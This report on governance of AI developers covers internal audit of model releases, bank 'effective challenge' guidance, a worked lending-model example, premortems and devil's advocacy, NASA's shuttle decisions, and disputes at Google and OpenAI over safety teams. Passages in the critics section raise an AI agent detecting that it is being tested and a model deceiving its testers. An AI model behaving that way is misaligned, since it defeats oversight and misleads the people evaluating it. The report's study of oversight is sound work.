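The auditors then separately interview the testers, the product manager, two members of the advisory group, the chief executive and the chair of the board committee. The product manager explains that he ordered the extra training because users found the models long-winded. The framework lets the company skip new tests after a "minor" change, and he decided that both changes were minor. The chief executive did not know about the open objection to Model E because the summary he received left it out. Two testers had doubts about Model B but had never heard of the register, so the lack of recorded objections to that model does not show that staff had no concerns.

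The late papers and the unanswered objection are failures to follow clear rules. The extra training is a more serious problem, because the product manager followed the framework and an untested version still reached the public. The rule at fault lets the person who wants a change decide whether it needs testing.

Management sees the draft report first so that it can correct errors and respond. The head of product argues that a week of training in brevity could not have taught a model to hack. He may be right, but nobody tested the claim, so the auditors keep their rating of "high". They recommend that the chief risk officer decide which changes are minor, using a written definition, and that the testers examine the released versions of C and E within 30 days. The final report gives each recommendation an owner and a deadline. The chief audit executive presents it to the board's safety committee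 and answers some questions without the chief executive present.

The new tests show no change in Model C. Model E solves slightly more hacking tasks than the tested version did, though not enough to require extra safeguards. The finding stands, because the company had no way of knowing this when it released the model. Four months later, the auditors confirm that the new rule is in the framework. They keep the finding open until the next release, when they can check whether the chief risk officer uses it.

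Even if all five releases had been clean, the board should have been cautious, because a gate that fails on one release in four has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of handling five in a row correctly. Auditors can learn more from steps that occur often, such as the handling of dozens of objections. They should also state what they compared the releases with, because a company can follow its framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model if the framework is weak.

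### Which developers have internal auditors

Schuett found that, based on public information available in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though a company might have one that it had not disclosed or that went by another name. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw "little evidence" that assurance at frontier developers covered governance, organisation-wide controls or compliance with safety frameworks. Assurance consisted mainly of external tests of particular capabilities and safeguards, plus security certificates. They cite a paper from May 2025 for this, two months before the European Commission published its Code of Practice, so the observation may not reflect what companies have done since.

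Neither paper names a frontier developer whose internal auditors cover AI safety, and neither can rule out that one exists today. Big technology companies already had audit departments in 2022, so Google and Meta may have auditors who could examine a model release, but that does not show that those auditors examine releases. The situation at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is even less clear.

Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describe internal and external assessments of the company's risks. An internal auditor would examine whether those assessments work, but the assessments themselves do not show whether Anthropic has one. Nor does its stock market listing on 19 November. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Anthropic chose Nasdaq, which proposed a similar rule in 2013 and then withdrew it. Even an audit team set up for a listing might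 spend its time on the accounts.

The Code of Practice commits OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to making someone responsible for assurance, but internal audit is only one way to provide it. Outsiders may not learn which one a company has chosen. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that companies have to disclose so little that outsiders struggle to judge their governance.

OpenAI and Anthropic have board committees that could receive an auditor's reports. Anthropic could use the safety and risk committee described in a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The natural choice at OpenAI would be the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, whose chair does not sit on the company's board.

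## Effective challenge, and how a small firm can practise it

A company with a dozen employees will not set up an audit department and may have no risk staff. NIST suggests that such firms rely on effective challenge instead. US bank supervisors developed the idea for much larger organisations, and their account of it helps explain why some reviews change decisions and others only produce paperwork.

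### Incentives, competence and influence

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It used "model" to mean a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a faulty model or by using a sound one for the wrong purpose. SR 11-7 made effective challenge a guiding principle for managing this risk. It defined the term as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes, and it named incentives, competence and influence as the three conditions for it.

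The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. Its version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), describes each condition in enough detail for a reader to work out what happens when only that condition is missing.

A reviewer has good incentives if she loses nothing by finding a fault. It helps to separate her from the developers and to pay her for the quality of her reviews. Without good incentives, a reviewer who understands the model and could stop it may still explain away faults that would delay a launch. The supervisors saw this problem in the staff who use a model's results, who know the business and have their managers' attention but rarely question a result that benefits them. For example, a loan officer who earns a commission on each loan will complain when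 the model refuses a good customer but not when it accepts a bad one.

A reviewer who lacks only competence may have a veto and no stake in the launch, but she cannot follow the statistics. She has to ask the developer whether the model is sound, so in effect the developer reviews his own work. The supervisors wanted reviewers to understand both the modelling and the business that would use the model. They regarded the developer as an important source of information, but thought reviewers should not rely on him alone.

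A reviewer who lacks only influence writes an accurate report that nobody acts on. JPMorgan's risk staff were in this position when they reported the London whale's breaches. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank within the organisation and support from senior management. The supervisors say a bank can demonstrate it by pointing to models it changed because of a review. They also told banks not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed.

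A firm whose reviews achieve little should find out which condition for effective challenge is missing, because each one needs a different remedy. For example, more training will not help if nobody reads the reviewer's reports, and a reviewer who cannot interpret a test gains little from having a veto.

### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Effective challenge now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. Expertise and standing correspond to competence and influence in the 2011 guidance, but independence is narrower than incentives. In 2011 the supervisors treated independence as one way to give reviewers good incentives, alongside pay and corporate culture. A reviewer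 in a separate department whose bonus depends on this year's profit is formally independent but still has a reason to approve the model. The new definition mentions neither pay nor culture, although the agencies warn about conflicting incentives elsewhere in the guidance. The older wording is more useful to a small firm, which may have no separate departments but can still ask what its reviewer stands to gain or lose.

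The agencies also made the guidance much less demanding. It sets no enforceable standards, and they will not criticise a bank simply for not following it. They can still act when poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The 2011 text called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the new one lets the bank decide the timing.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. The FDIC had previously exempted most of the banks it supervises with less than $1 billion in assets.

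The agencies now consider the rigour and effectiveness of a review more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The 2011 guidance already advised banks to judge independence "by actions and outcomes", so the change is smaller than it seems. The test is sensible, since a separate validation team can approve everything it sees. But supervisors will find it harder to apply, because they have to read the reviews rather than just check an organisation chart. A bank that wants to save money could also cite the new wording to justify disbanding its validation team.

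SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, or agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The agencies described both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as one that calculates a credit score from an applicant's financial records. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves.

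The OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies would ask "in the near future" for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request invites comments and imposes no rules. It was still only a plan on 12 June, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, though examiners had already begun asking banks how they used AI in lending. By October the three agencies were also asking what limits banks placed on AI agents and how banks could shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The FDIC has also published its own request for information, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*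 shows that this is separate from the joint request and concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

The OCC also issued a framework for its examiners on its own on 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It covers the technologies that the April guidance left out, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out. The framework creates no new requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

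The OCC's supervisory framework lets banks adapt the independence and frequency of reviews to the possible consequences of each use of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing a high-stakes system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. These criteria resemble the competence and influence that effective challenge requires, but they do not ensure that overseers have any incentive to intervene.

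### A practice for large banks and a substitute for small firms

Bank supervisors and NIST recommend effective challenge for different reasons, which can cause confusion. In a large bank, it takes place within the lines of defence. Under the 2011 guidance, a business unit owns each model and its risk. Risk-control staff organise the independent review and can restrict the model's use. Internal audit checks whether effective challenge happens and whether the reviewers have the right incentives. Challenge is part of the second line's job, so a bank could not use it as an excuse for having no second line.

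NIST's suggestion that effective challenge can replace separate lines of defence is meant for small organisations, so a frontier developer cannot reasonably cite it as grounds for having no risk department.

The bank supervisors treated small size mainly as a reason to expect less of a bank, and they did not test whether challenge can replace separate departments. The substitution also has a drawback, because a large bank's auditors check its challengers and a small firm usually has nobody to do that. The small firm therefore needs to keep a record that lets an outsider judge whether the challenge was real.

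### A lending model at a company of twelve

Suppose a 12-person company builds a model that scores personal loan applications and sells it to small lenders. The company and its figures are invented. Its rules apply the 2011 conditions to a much smaller firm than the supervisors had in mind.

The staff are a chief executive, a lead modeller, two junior modellers, four engineers, a product manager, two salespeople and an office manager. The challenger is an engineer who used to assess loan applications at a bank and has written none of the model's code. She spends one day a week on reviews, less than 2% of the company's working time. An outside director, a retired credit officer who owns no shares in the company, sets her bonus according to the quality of her reviews. Launch dates and sales have no effect on it.

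No new model or significant change can reach customers without her signature. If she and the lead modeller disagree, they have two working days to agree on a test that would settle the matter. If they cannot agree on one, the chief executive and the outside director decide together, and the release waits if those two also disagree.

Before the build, the lead modeller writes a page on what the model is for and what it assumes. The model will estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year, and lenders will refuse anyone whose estimate is above 10%. He plans to calculate income from the last three months of bank statements. The challenger objects that a fruit picker or a hotel worker may earn most of a year's income in one season. The modeller replies that many applicants can supply only three months of statements. They keep his plan but agree to report the test results separately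 for people with irregular incomes.

The team tests the model on 2,000 past loans that it had not used for training. The model would have refused 400 borrowers, of whom 63 (about 16%) defaulted. That rate is above the 10% limit, but the refusals no longer look justified once the challenger separates the two groups.

| Borrowers' income | Loans tested | Refused by the model | Refused borrowers who had defaulted |
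|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1,700 | 280 | 56 (20%) |
| Irregular | 300 | 120 | 7 (about 6%) |
| All | 2,000 | 400 | 63 (about 16%) |

The model would have turned away 120 people with irregular incomes who, as a group, defaulted less often than the lenders' limit allowed. The lead modeller answers that seven defaults are too few to prove anything. He has a point, because if the true default rate in this group were 10%, there would still be seven or fewer defaults among the 120 about 8% of the time by chance. He proposes to release the model on 1 June, as the company has promised its largest customer, and to review the figures after six months.

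The two agree on the numbers but not on whether to wait, so no test can settle their disagreement within two days. The challenger tells the chief executive and the director that six months of use would not provide the missing evidence, because lenders would never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The only mistakes the company could see would be bad loans that the model had accepted. The director agrees, then the chief executive reluctantly does too, and they postpone the release by three weeks.

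The modellers rebuild the income calculation to use 12 months of statements. If an applicant with an irregular income cannot supply a full year, the model gives no score and the lender's staff decide. On the same 300 loans to people with irregular incomes, the new version refuses 50 borrowers, of whom six (12%) had defaulted. It accepts the other 70 whom the old version would have refused, of whom one had defaulted.

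The company's rules require it to pay for an outside review when it first releases a new model, when it moves into a different kind of lending, and when the challenger has helped to design the part under review. Two of these conditions apply here. The model is new, and the challenger suggested the 12-month calculation, so she has a reason to want it to work. The team also used the same loans to choose the change and to measure the improvement, so the change may look better than it is.

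The director hires a statistician for four days to test the revised model on 1,000 loans from a lender whose data the team has never used. In line with the 2011 advice on external reviewers, the statistician gets a written scope of work, and a member of staff who can understand the results is responsible for following them up.

The improvement holds on the new loans. The statistician also points out that both samples contain only loans to people a lender had approved, so the tests cannot show how accurately the model judges people whom lenders used to refuse. The company has no data to test this. It states the limitation in the document it gives customers, as the bank supervisors expected of model suppliers. The challenger signs, and the model goes on sale on 22 June.

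In September, after release, the challenger checks how often lenders' staff have overridden the model. The supervisors regarded frequent overrides as a sign that a model may need revision. At one lender, staff have reversed 18 of the 60 refusals they examined, mostly for applicants returning from parental leave, whose income over the past 12 months understates what they now earn. The change made to correct the earlier error caused this problem, so the review begins again.

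The written record takes up two pages. For each objection, it gives the date, the evidence, the builders' reply, the decision and the names of those who made it. It also includes an objection that the challenger lost, in which she wanted to remove the length of time an applicant had lived at one address, but a test showed that removing it changed the model's result for almost nobody. The record should let someone who has never seen the model understand why it works as it does, which the 2011 supervisors also expected of a bank's documentation.

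If the company had built its product on a frontier developer's language model, the challenger would also have to repeat the main tests after each update to that model, because the developer might update it without changing anything the company can see. The 2011 guidance suggests that a bank that cannot see the code of a supplier's product can vary the inputs slightly to check whether the results change more than they should, and compare the results with those of another model. The bank also needs a plan for what to do if the supplier withdraws the product.

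### Signs of real challenge and signs of ritual

The best evidence that challenge works is a series of decisions it changed. In the lending example, the company redesigned a calculation and gave up three weeks of sales. Accepting a delay like this is stronger evidence than rewording a report, because the delay costs the company money.

The dates in the record also help show whether reviewers joined early enough. An objection raised before the team chose a design can still change it with little rework. If every objection is dated after the company announced the launch, the reviewers probably joined too late to change much. A good record includes some objections that failed, with the reasons, because a challenger who always wins may be raising only safe points. If every objection fails, the challenger may have no influence.

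Ritual challenge often looks tidy. The reviewer asks the same questions about every model, comments on the wording of documents, and gives her approval on the planned date. Serious problems go on a list to fix after release, and nobody fixes them. The company may praise her for being constructive while giving her no time to run her own tests.

A small firm cannot judge whether its challenge is effective from the number of changed decisions alone. Suppose one release in five has a flaw serious enough to require a change, and a capable challenger finds half of these flaws. She will then change one release in ten on average. If the firm makes six releases in two years, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that she changes none of them. The chance that she changes none in 40 releases is only about 1.5%, so that result would be good reason to suspect that the challenge is a ritual. A large bank can complete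 40 reviews quickly, but a small firm may take a decade.

A company should not reward its challenger for the number of changes she obtains, because she could raise that number with trivial demands. It can learn more by occasionally planting a known error in a test version of a model. If she misses the error, she may lack the skill or the time. If she reports it and nobody responds, the company lacks a way to act on what she finds.

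### Can colleagues in a small firm be independent?

The challenger in the lending company works a few desks away from the lead modeller and has lunch with him. Like many employees of young companies, she probably holds share options, which will be worth nothing if the company fails. A small company might lose its only big customer over a three-week delay that a large bank could absorb. A sceptic would argue that no rule about bonuses or signatures can make her independent under these conditions.

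The sceptic is largely right about any single colleague. The bonus rule removes one source of pressure but leaves the friendship and the share options. The 2011 supervisors offer only a partial answer. They did not regard independence as an end in itself, and they accepted that developers may be the best people to do some of the checking, provided that an independent party critically reviews their work and does further checks. The banks they wrote for could usually find such a party among their own staff, but a company of 12 may have to look outside.

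Small companies that do not compete could inexpensively arrange a peer swap, sending each other a reviewer for a few days before an important release. A company that works in lending, for example, might exchange reviewers with one that builds models for insurers. The visitor would have relevant skills and no shares in the company under review. But if two companies review each other, each has a reason to be lenient in the hope of lenient treatment in return. Three companies can reduce this problem by having the first review the second, the second review the third, and the third review the first, so that none reviews its own reviewer. The companies would also need confidentiality agreements, and a visitor might miss problems that take weeks of familiarity to notice.

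Paid reviewers can bring scarcer skills and do not expect a favourable review in return. The supervisors warned banks to weigh the benefit against the fee and the time outsiders need to understand a company's data and systems. A reviewer who hopes for more work also has a reason to be lenient. In the lending example, the outside director chose the statistician, which made it harder for the chief executive to pick a lenient reviewer.

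A named board member can supply the influence an engineer lacks. A chief executive can easily put off an employee's memo, but a director can insist on an answer and have it recorded in the minutes. But many directors of young companies represent investors and may want the launch as much as the founders do. The best choice is a director with little or no financial stake, whom the challenger can contact without the chief executive's permission. Such a director may know little about modelling and will depend on others to explain the evidence.

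None of these people is likely to meet all three conditions alone, but together they can. The engineer understands the model, the outside reviewer has little stake in the launch, and the director has the standing to delay it. The arrangement fails if the chief executive controls what each of them learns from the others, so the engineer must be able to send her objections directly to both the reviewer and the director. This seems a reasonable answer to the sceptic, but it rests on an argument from bank guidance, which contains no data on whether such arrangements work in firms this small.

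Supervision will not reliably fill the gap. SR 26-2 is not aimed at a 12-person supplier or at most of the small lenders that buy from it. State financial regulators may ask some questions. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of those regulators, released an AI framework on 16 September 2026 with supplements on suppliers, model risk and consumer protection for companies that are not banks. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* describes the framework as a discretionary tool, and each state decides how much of it to use.

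Headcount is also a poor guide to how independent a review needs to be, because a company of 12 can sell a model that scores hundreds of thousands of people. The OCC's November framework bases its controls on the consequences of failure. Its examples place AI that makes real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk levels and AI that assists with underwriting in the second highest, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The OCC designed these levels mainly for generative and agentic systems, but the reasoning applies equally well to a simpler credit model.

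A company that cannot arrange enough independent review for a high-stakes use can still reduce the stakes. It might sell a credit-scoring model to only one lender at first, limit the size of the loans the model scores, or let the model approve applications but leave every refusal to the lender's staff. These limits would slow the company's growth but also reduce the harm from any flaw its reviewers missed.

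## Critics with a say in design decisions

The challenger at the lending company questioned the income calculation before anyone had built it, when it would have been easy to change. An internal critic is a person or team whose job is to find flaws in a design or a safety argument. Critics can do the most good at that early stage, provided that the designers have to take the criticism into account while they still have choices.

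The simplest method is to ask one team member to argue against the plan as a devil's advocate. In a premortem, the whole team imagines that the project has failed and explains why. A red team attacks the system itself. A standing team of critics can attack the company's safety arguments similarly, by looking for evidence against claims such as "this model does not deceive its testers". A technical authority is an engineer or group of engineers whose consent a project needs before it departs from a technical requirement.

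| Method | What the critics receive | What they produce | When they act | Power over the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The preferred plan and the reasons for it | The case against the plan | Before the team commits itself | Persuasion only |
| Premortem | A briefing on a draft plan | A list of possible causes of failure, with remedies | Before the main work starts | The project manager decides what to change |
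| Red team | A prototype or finished system and a goal, such as making it leak data | Successful attacks, with the steps to repeat them | From the first prototype onwards | Depends on the rules for release |
| Standing team of critics | A draft safety argument and its evidence | A written critique and experiments that test the argument | Before executives rely on the argument | Usually advises |
| Technical authority | Requirements, requests for exceptions and test results | Consent or refusal | At each exception and before release | The project needs its consent |

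Suppose a company is designing an AI agent to install software on customers' computers. A devil's advocate might argue that the agent should only suggest commands for a person to run. In a premortem, someone might write that the agent installed a malicious program whose name resembled a real one's. A red team would put such a program on a test server and see whether the agent installed it. If the company argues that the agent is safe because it never exceeded its permissions in tests, the standing critics would ask whether the agent could tell it was being tested. A product manager who wanted to let the agent run outside an isolated environment would have to convince the technical authority.

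### Assigned and sincere dissent

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. Management researchers later borrowed the idea, and Charles Schwenk combined the results of their experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Researchers usually compared the method with an expert's recommendation that nobody criticised, which is a fairly weak test because almost any criticism might do better than none. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan, improved on the uncriticised recommendation too.

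A later experiment used a "hidden profile", a problem in which each group member holds a clue that the others lack, so the group must share its clues to find the best answer. Groups often fail because they discuss what everybody already knows. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon gave groups a mystery of this kind and told one member of some groups to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning. Roberto (2012) reports that the groups with this devil's advocate performed much better than those without one.

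Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that playing a role could replace real disagreement. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to award for pain and suffering in an injury case. The researchers had scripted every message that a participant saw from the other three. All the participants favoured a low award. In some groups the other three appeared to agree, while in others one of them argued for a high award. She made the same arguments whether participants learned that this was her real opinion or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

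People who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position, although the technique is meant to make people question it.

The second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), used a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either did not know what the advocate thought, knew that she privately agreed with them, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. After eight rounds of discussion, they listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three. The difference from the third advocate is surprising, because she held the same view as the sincere dissenter and used the same words, and participants knew she meant them. Asking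 her to play a role was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with somebody who is playing a role, since they cannot hope to change her mind, and that playing a role takes no courage.

These results fit Schwenk's if sincere dissent works better than assigned dissent and assigned dissent usually works better than none. The first experiment is harder to reconcile with his because the devil's advocate made people more one-sided. The type of problem may explain the difference. In a hidden profile, an advocate's questions can bring out facts that somebody in the room already has, but the injury case called for a judgement and had no missing facts to find. Nemeth also measured thoughts and solutions, and a group can consider both sides carefully and still choose badly.

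Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied how 67 groups of three employees and managers from businesses and public organisations searched for information. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they prefer, and real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation, so a less confident group may search more evenly. An AI team that is confident in its model faces the same temptation to choose tests that will support its view.

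Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement chose the best candidate more often, even when no member had initially favoured that person, and more often still when one member had.

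A manager cannot order people to disagree sincerely, but can find out whether they already do. Before a design meeting, the manager can ask each engineer to write down which option they prefer and why, then choose reviewers from those who disagree. If a reviewer opposes the plan, the manager should ask them to argue their own case and avoid calling them the devil's advocate.

Nemeth doubts red teams too, because role-playing critics often lack authenticity. Her objection has less force when the red team produces evidence, because a working attack on an AI agent is just as alarming if the person who found it privately likes the product. It matters more for critics who have only arguments, and colleagues may well dismiss a permanent critic's objections as part of the job.

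### The premortem and its 30%

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem with a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. The Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, was one of the organisations that adopted it. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, from EFCOG, an association of contractors that run facilities for the US Department of Energy, describes the method in detail.

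The project manager first briefs people from every part of the project, such as design, operations and safety, plus a "wild card" who does not work on it. A facilitator then tells them to imagine that the project has failed completely. They write down causes in silence for up to 20 minutes, so that the most talkative people cannot steer the rest. They then take turns reading out one cause each until none are left. The group works out a response to each cause, and everyone can mark the three that worry them most. The exercise takes about three hours.

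A 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, and somebody who lists 13 causes of failure instead of ten may have added three trivial ones. Klein cited the paper as showing that imagining an event as having already happened increases people's ability to identify the correct reasons for it by 30%, an error that Collins points out in *The premortem*. EFCOG gives a third version, an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. The paper does support one detail of the method. The effect came mainly from certainty and much less from looking back in time, so the facilitator should state the failure as a fact.

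Savannah River's own records cover 39 premortems, in which teams identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 each. For the projects that later compiled a full risk register, EFCOG counted 425 entries and traced 313 of them (74%) to the premortem. That share may partly reflect timing, because the premortem always came first, when the obvious risks were still unrecorded, and EFCOG had no comparison group that began with another method. The premortems also missed some serious risks. Later reviews found the remaining 26%, and the proportion of serious risks among them was about the same as in the premortems.

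Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, suggested better changes to the plan, and were more likely to identify the rare, severe problems that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. The experiment used only one scenario, but the participants did this kind of work professionally.

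Collins also reports a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues with 178 students, who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an influenza epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The rise is justified if the solutions work, but an AI team could also leave a premortem reassured by solutions that nobody has tested.

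Two other studies point to weaknesses in premortems. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members, from the start of a year-long project. Each team named about 18 causes of failure and almost as many remedies. A common worry was that the game was too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that the exercise reduced overconfidence but led people to blame imagined failures on things they could not control, such as bad luck. An AI team might blame criminals or a careless customer without mentioning that it cut a week of testing. A facilitator can address both problems by asking everyone for at least one cause that was the team's own fault and recording which design decisions changed as a result.

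### How far the experiments apply to engineers

Much of this research used students, who typically meet once, work on a problem somebody else invented and lose nothing if they choose badly. Engineers on an AI project know far more about their problem, have worked together for months, have a manager in the room, and may own shares whose value depends on the launch.

These differences could push the results either way. An expert's objection contains more information than a student's, so dissent may be more valuable in a real team. But a computer script supplied the dissent in Nemeth's experiments, whereas an engineer who could lose a promotion may keep quiet. The experiments therefore measure the effect of dissent once it is voiced, and provide very little evidence about whether a company's engineers will voice it.

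Some researchers have tested people closer to the workplace, including the managers in the 2002 experiment and the torpedo engineers. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied middle managers who did strategic planning, and again found that groups using organised conflict made better decisions than groups seeking consensus. Even these participants worked in temporary groups without their own bosses.

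Requiring people to use such methods does not ensure that they do, or that anyone checks whether the methods help. A 2004 US law requires intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, but Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one agency and found that a third never used them. Analysts with training used them more, while time pressure made no significant difference. Coulthart also reviewed a sample of the research and rated the evidence for devil's advocacy, one of these techniques, as moderate to strong. However, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, observe that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation in intelligence work.

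### NASA before Challenger

The experiments do not account for power, which decided the outcome at NASA. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal properly. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight, and the forecast was far colder than that.

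NASA managers on the conference call criticised the recommendation sharply. Thiokol's managers asked for a short break to discuss it. During the break, a senior manager told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch, and the engineers had no vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven people aboard died.

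The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who gave final approval had not known of the engineers' objections, and that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call. The objections went to managers who wanted to launch, and no independent person could pass them on.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan complicated this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The engineers' charts were weak, and they showed that hot gas had leaked past an O-ring on a warm day as well as on the coldest one. Over several years, engineers and managers had accepted damage to the rings as normal because no flight had failed, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". She argued that this acceptance was partly why the engineers could not prove their case that night.

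Even so, the managers were wrong to make the engineers prove that the launch was unsafe, when the contractor normally had to show that it was safe. An AI company makes the same mistake if it won't delay a release until a critic proves that the model is dangerous. When the tests are new and there is little data, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose.

### Columbia and the technical authority

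NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters after Challenger, but the shuttle programme continued to pay for much of the shuttle's safety work. On 16 January 2003, insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Engineers tried several times to get pictures of the wing from military cameras, but the managers in charge did not pursue the requests. One engineer wrote an email warning of grave danger but never sent it. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

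The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that engineers had again had to prove that something was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. The board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule, so it would gain nothing by granting a programme manager a waiver.

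NASA followed this advice at first. It gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers, each with a personal warrant for a particular field. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA moved most of this authority to the engineering departments of its field centres, which put the critics closer to the work than the investigators had proposed. Engineering, safety and crew health have separate lines of authority. NASA still pays the people in these roles separately from the projects they review, and project managers need their agreement to accept certain risks. If they refuse, the disagreement goes to more senior officials and can reach the administrator.

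In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to support the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two men did not appeal. Discovery flew safely in July.

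One safe flight cannot show that Griffin was right, since Challenger's O-rings had also survived earlier flights. But the process was better than in 1986. The objection reached Griffin in time and came from people with standing, and he had to give his reasons under his own name. An AI company can copy this process without giving its critics an absolute veto. However, the head of an organisation who is confident enough can still overrule any authority that answers to them, as Griffin did.

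### Google's ethics researchers and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google. In 2020 they worked with outside academics on a paper about the risks of large language models, including biased training data, the energy used in training, and fluent text that misleads readers. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. In December 2020 Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, argued that the paper had not met the company's standards and had ignored relevant work. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared that March.

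The team's job was research, and neither woman had formal power over the design of Google's products. Their influence came mainly from publishing, and the managers whose technology they criticised controlled what they could publish. That arrangement was flawed, whatever one thinks of the paper's quality.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share and that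 the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

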